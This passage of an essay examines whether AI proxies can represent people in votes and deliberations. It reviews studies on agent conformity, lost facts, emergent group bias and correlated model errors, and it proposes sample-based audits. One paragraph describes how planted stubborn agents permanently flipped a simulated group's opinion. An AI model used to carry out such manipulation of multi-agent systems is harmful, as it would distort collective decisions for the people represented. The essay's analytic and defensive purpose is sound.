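Those models are now very old, and later results are less uniform. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025), which used mostly small models, also found that Republican agents moved towards the neutral agent. But on some topics, agents from the same party reinforced one another's views, as in an echo chamber.

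*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each agent received some of the facts about a dispute and an assigned answer, yes or no. After three rounds, the group's majority answer matched the one the model gave on its own 59% to 76% of the time, depending on the model, the topic and who could talk to whom. A coin toss would match about half the time, so the pull towards the model's own answer was noticeable but far from total. Agents told to judge people's interests moved towards their models' default opinions in a similar way.

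By the third round, between 22% and 72% of the important facts had also disappeared from the agents' messages, and specific details were more likely to disappear than general claims. That is a serious problem for representatives, because a discussion is supposed to bring in details like one resident's particular circumstances. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but didn't reliably preserve the facts.

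Stubbornness can be a fault too. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulated jury failed to deliberate properly because its members were too hard to persuade. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents debated a constitution, and two of the six model families failed to keep up an assigned adversarial role. A good representative has to hold its position under social pressure and reconsider when it hears an argument that would have persuaded its principal, so tests should cover both.

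### Biases that arise between agents

Groups can also develop a bias that their members didn't have individually. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents from a group of 24 and rewarded each pair for choosing the same letter. The agents didn't know they belonged to a group, and each could see only its own last five rounds. With three of the four models, a group settled on one letter by about the 15th round.

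The groups favoured some letters over others, although any letter would have worked equally well. This happened even when the models had shown no significant preference in their opening choices. The bias came from how the models reacted to what had happened so far. When the researchers gave one model two histories that were identical except that M and Q were swapped, it chose M 85% of the time in one and Q only 45% of the time in the other. Testing each agent alone before the discussion would have missed this bias.

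Such a bias is more certain to decide the outcome in a larger group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups choosing between two words. In one case using GPT-4o, the share of runs that ended on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. In the jury theorem, a larger group is also more certain to reach one outcome, but that outcome is the right answer.

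Conformity can also hold a group in a position that its model would normally reject. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents how many others held each of two opinions and asked them to choose. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted the results well:

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

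P is the chance that an agent chooses the first opinion, and m is that opinion's lead in the group, from −1 to 1. The model's own lean is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group is against that opinion, the chance falls to 8%, so the group tends to keep its majority opinion.

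An attacker could exploit this. In one simulation, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their position to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 had left.

None of these agents represented anyone, and a proxy with clear instructions from its principal might resist the majority better. A secret ballot would also help, since proxies that vote without seeing the others' votes can't follow the majority. But it would not protect them from a bias they had already picked up in discussion.

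### Whether more suppliers would help

Competition between suppliers, which Hidalgo proposed to limit any one company's power, could also reduce shared errors, but the leading models may be too alike for it to prevent many ordinary mistakes. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Google models. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems and found that a majority of them chose the same wrong option in nine of 11 multiple-choice cases.

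Mixing strong and weak models does more to make errors independent. The errors of leading models and small open ones correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models also made more errors. On general questions, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On safety questions, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

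A panel of judges can include a few weak models for variety, but the same mixture would be hard to justify for representatives, because a town would be giving worse representation to the residents who got weak models.

Mixing models also doesn't necessarily preserve what people know. Wan and colleagues found that groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the important facts in news disputes, compared with 36% for groups combining three GPT models. Most of this apparent benefit of diversity could have come from including models that keep more facts on their own. In fully connected groups running on a single model, GPT-4.1 kept 32%, Gemini 65% and Qwen 72%, an average of 56%.

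### Private information and separate human votes

Journeys in the road experiment were shorter when agents received different information. In groups of 20 agents, the average journey took 71 minutes when everyone saw yesterday's times and 95 minutes when everyone received the tip and warning. When only five agents received the tip and warning and the rest saw the times, the average was 65 minutes. An organiser could also give agents different information, or private random numbers, to spread people across appointments or servers.

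Votes are different, because a proxy shouldn't decide at random what its principal wants. The useful private information is what each principal knows that the others don't. A resident who once saw the river reach her garden fence should be able to tell her agent, and the agent should pass that on.

Human votes can help reveal the remaining errors if organisers count them separately from the proxies' votes. Comparing the two totals isn't enough, because people who turn out to vote may differ from those who leave it to a proxy. A better check, similar to the random reviews suggested for Habermolt, is to ask a sample of represented people to vote before seeing their proxies' choices, then compare each person's vote with her proxy's.

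Suppose organisers ask 1,000 people in the 52 to 48 vote to vote for themselves, then compare their votes with their proxies' votes. Proxies that are right 90% of the time will disagree with about 100 of them. If the errors are random, about 52 proxies will have turned a yes into a no and 48 will have done the reverse. If the proxies share the fault that turns support into opposition, all 100 errors will turn a yes into a no. Organisers could use the sample to tell these cases apart, which no individual voter could do, but the sampled people would have to take the vote seriously. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar check for AI judges, using a small set of trusted answers to find shared mistakes before relying on a majority.

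### Human voters share mistakes too

Human voters can also make correlated errors, because millions of people watch the same news, follow the same parties and believe the same rumours. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.05, an electorate of 50 million would be worth 20 independent voters under the same formula for effective voters. The jury theorem is therefore a good reason to prefer human elections only if people's errors are less correlated than their proxies' would be.

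There is little direct evidence on this. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. But the comparison favours people, because the right answer was defined as whatever most of the same 100 people had said. Kohli drew the human answers at random from a pool for each question, so the estimate can't account for groups who consistently make the same mistakes, such as readers of one newspaper. In the road experiment, people's habits varied much more than the agents', but choosing a road isn't much like voting on a tax.

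A stronger reason to worry about proxies is that they add their own errors to people's. Faithful proxies reproduce their principals' mistaken beliefs about the flood, and may also all misread the proposal in the same way. People's shared influences partly offset one another, because rival parties and newspapers often mislead their followers in opposite directions. But if nearly everyone's proxy runs on one model, no other model is used widely enough to offset its errors.

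One advantage of proxies is that a supplier that finds a fault in its model can correct every proxy running on it at once, whereas a false rumour can survive among people for years after journalists have disproved it. But the supplier could introduce a new fault just as quickly, so organisers would need to repeat their checks after every update.
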